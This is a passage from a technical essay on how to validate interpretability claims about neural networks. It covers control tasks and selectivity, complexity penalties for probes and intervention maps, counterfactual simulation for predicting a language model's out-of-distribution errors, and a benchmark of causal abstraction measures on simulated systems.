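| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had a much higher raw score than the probe at every model size. After the adjustment, the probe scored higher in every model with 160 million parameters or more. Tanyel and Ayvaz later found an error in the released code, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the size of the change supports Arora and colleagues' suspicion about DAS's lead.

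A control task would also have given reason to doubt the map for the carry in Llama's addition. Sutter and colleagues tried amounts other than the real one, 10, and the maps for these succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time. If we treat those amounts as control tasks, the map for 10 has a selectivity of at most 3.4 points.

However, a content can be present even when selectivity is low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same should be true of interventions. If a model separates singular from plural subjects very cleanly, a search can link that signal to any pair of words, and the control score rises because the content is there.

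Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best solution to the control task has no learned parameters, since it looks up each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for words it has not seen. A probe could be bad at this kind of memorising and still learn some other pattern that the network does not encode. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, presents them without these objections.

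### The price of a more complex map

When a complex map fits better than a simple one, the experimenter has to decide how much added complexity the gain in accuracy justifies. This was difficult in another of Hewitt and Liang's tasks, where the probe had to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. A simple probe was right 89.0 percent of the time, with a selectivity of 6.6. A non-linear one was right 92.3 percent of the time, with a selectivity of −0.7, which means that it learned the random task slightly better than the real one. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but selectivity fell by 7.3. The gain in accuracy may reflect real grammatical information that the simple probe could not extract, or it may come from the non-linear probe's own capacity, and we can't tell which from the two scores.

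It is also not obvious how to measure complexity. Hewitt and Liang limited their probes in six ways. Using fewer training examples worked well for parts of speech but made the probes much less accurate on grammatical dependencies. The most popular method, dropout (switching off random units during training), did not reliably improve selectivity.

In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed scoring a probe by the number of bits needed to describe it together with its errors. The same score can be applied to swaps. Suppose that a non-linear map takes 100,000 more bits to describe than a rotation, but predicts better and so needs a tenth of a bit less per swap to describe its errors. The two totals are equal at a million swaps. The score would therefore favor the rotation in an experiment with half a million swaps and the non-linear map in one with two million, although the network is the same.

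This method rules out the crudest spurious maps. If a task has two equally likely answers, a table with the answer to every swap needs one bit per entry and saves at most one bit per entry, so it never gives a net saving. But a map could instead contain the algorithm itself. It could identify from the hidden state which two inputs took part in the swap, run the algorithm on them, and output a state that leads to the right answer. The length of such a map is fixed, so with enough swaps it would save more bits than it takes to describe. Parasite features take even fewer bits to describe, because they need only a linear map.

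Comparing complexity works best when a simple map already fits one algorithm perfectly, as in the distributive law experiment by Sutter and colleagues. Using a RevNet to fit the other algorithm had no advantage there. Such clear comparisons are rare in language models.

### Predicting errors on altered tasks

If an explanation has to generalise, as Geiger and colleagues argue, then a genuine content should help predict what a network does with unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used DAS to locate the variables of an algorithm on ordinary prompts, and then used those variables to predict whether the model would answer altered prompts correctly. They worked with five tasks:

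- indirect object identification;
- the question of whether a price lies between two limits;
- facts about cities and other entities from RAVEL;
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects;
- UnlearnHP, an instruction-following task from research on making models act as if they had never learned something.

They altered each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer, and chose alterations that made the model less accurate.

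Their main method, counterfactual simulation, reverses the usual roles in a swap by using the unfamiliar prompt as the source and ordinary prompts that the model is known to answer correctly as the bases. Suppose the model answers "Juana" to an unfamiliar sentence in which Juana was named first. If it reached that answer in the usual way, part of its state should carry the value "the first name is right". The experimenter copies that part into the model's runs on many familiar sentences with other names. The method predicts that "Juana" was correct if the model then gives the first name in most of them, and that it was an error if the copied state has erratic effects.

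The researchers compared this with two standard methods. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe to predict correctness from hidden states that the experimenter has chosen without causal evidence, such as the state at the last word of the prompt. The scores are the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table covers six of the ten alterations:

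| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy, before and after | Best standard method | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Prices, another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.858 | 0.931 |
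| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten alterations, and its average score was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods. It had no general advantage on unaltered prompts. For example, a probe at the last word scored 0.955 on the price task, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. On indirect objects, the same kind of probe's score fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing, when the sentences were rephrased.

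These results are good evidence that DAS often finds something the model uses. A direction that only happened to work on the training prompts would be unlikely to fail specifically on the unfamiliar prompts that the model gets wrong. The advantage was largest for the indirect-object and price tasks, where researchers know the algorithm best, and small for MMLU, where the algorithm described only the multiple-choice format that the questions share.

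The test is also partly independent of IIA. Variables with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this relationship did not hold as IIA approached 1. Some states in early layers had a high IIA but poorly predicted correctness on altered prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. They recommend choosing the better predictor when two candidate states have similar IIAs.

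This method could miss some errors if the experimenter infers the variable's expected value from the model's own answer. Suppose the model wrongly represents the second name as the right one and answers accordingly. Copying that state into the familiar sentences then makes the model give the second name in every one, as its original answer implies, so the experimenter wrongly predicts that the original answer was correct.

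Tests on new inputs exclude contents that depend on the details of the training sample. For example, the maps for untrained Pythia models failed on unfamiliar names. Parasite features are harder to exclude. The one that linked a sentence's topic to its sentiment worked on words not used in the search, because the two directions it joined also exist for those words. Such a feature might still predict the model's errors poorly, since the model does not rely on it. Huang and colleagues did not test this, because their comparison did not include a known spurious content.

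### Testing the measures on systems with known workings

For a language model, there is no known correct explanation against which to check a measure's judgment of a content. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues therefore used ten simulated systems for which they had correct high-level explanations. These included a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a 1970s microprocessor, and a small transformer whose weights a compiler had set to rank numbers by size. They tested how well more than thirty measures distinguished correct explanations from deliberately broken ones. Measures based on interventions did best, while those based on matching outputs, or on whether a probe could decode the right variables, did not distinguish them reliably.

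They also introduced a measure of their own, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It is the average disagreement between the system and the explanation over randomly chosen interventions, which may set several variables at once. It includes a faithfulness test, which disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant and counts any effect as an error. Six smaller experiments each contained one planted error:

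| Planted error | IIA | CAE without the faithfulness test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden resource affects the number of prey | missed | missed | detected |
| A hidden backup path can change the output | missed | missed | detected |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but a later step compensates | missed | detected | detected |
| The explanation treats a side effect as a cause of the output | detected | detected | detected |
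| The explanation is wrong only about states that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| The explanation treats a cause of the output as a side effect | missed | detected | detected |

The backup path resembles the dormant units in earlier examples. The output is 1 if m is 1 or if two extra variables, a and b, differ. While a and b are both 0, the output equals m, and every swap of m confirms the explanation. Setting a to 1 makes the output 1 even when m is 0, but an experimenter can discover this only by changing a or b, which the explanation treats as irrelevant.

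The compensating step is a less serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a network encodes. The system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. Both give 2x + 3, and they also agree after any swap of m between inputs. They disagree if we set m to 6 directly, since the system then gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. But if we multiply the system's m by 1.5 before comparing, the explanation is exactly right. The two descriptions differ only in the units of m, so it is not a major fault that IIA does not detect the difference.

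The IIA results for the last two rows are surprising. In the last experiment, m is 2x + 1 and the output is 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes the output from x alone as 3x + 2. If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 3, copying m from the source gives an output of 11, where the explanation predicts 5. Ordinary interchange interventions on m should therefore reveal the error. But these interventions copy only states that some input produces, so they should miss an error about states that no input produces. Both results probably depend on noise in the simulations or on how Méloux and colleagues implemented IIA.

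The first two planted errors show what the faithfulness test adds, so the study supports the test more strongly than the rest of the benchmark might suggest. But of the ten larger systems, only the logic circuit and the gene network contain variables that the explanation leaves out, so the test had nothing to disturb in the other eight.

The test is also harder to apply to a trained network. In the small network from Makelov and colleagues, the output is 2·h2 + h3, h3 carries the number, and h2 is always 0. Random noise in h2 changes the output, so the test rejects the correct explanation that h3 alone carries the number. We could instead replace each left-over unit with its value from another real input. The explanation based on h3 then passes, because h2 stays at 0 and h1 has no effect. The rival explanation based on the direction h1 + h2 fails, because changing h3 from 1 to 5 changes the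 output from 1 to 5 while h1 + h2 stays the same. But this works only if the units are the right parts to replace one at a time. If we treat h1 + h2 as a left-over part when we test h3, replacing it changes the output, and the explanation based on h3 fails.

The number of interventions also matters. Thirty were enough to expose most of the broken explanations. In the transformer that ranks numbers, the planted error appeared only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one of every 15 inputs when the sequence has 15 numbers. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to sequence length. An explanation that is wrong about one input in a thousand would take thousands of random interventions to expose, unless the experimenter knew which inputs to test.

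Méloux and colleagues built the mapping between each system and its explanation by hand, and they acknowledge that CAE alone does not exclude mappings made complicated enough to pass. Their results therefore show which measures can be used to judge a given mapping, but not what happens when a search adjusts the mapping to score well.

Some misleading contents would pass even if an experimenter used all of these safeguards. For example, the network discussed earlier stores three numbers, i, j and k, in separate units and adds them in one step. The proposal that it first computes i + j needs only a linear map, with no complexity to penalise, and makes correct predictions for any new numbers. Its CAE is zero because every way of setting the first two units to a given sum has the same effect on the output, and no unit is left over for the faithfulness test. Only the substructure test, which looks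 for i and j inside the supposed sum, would reveal the mistake.
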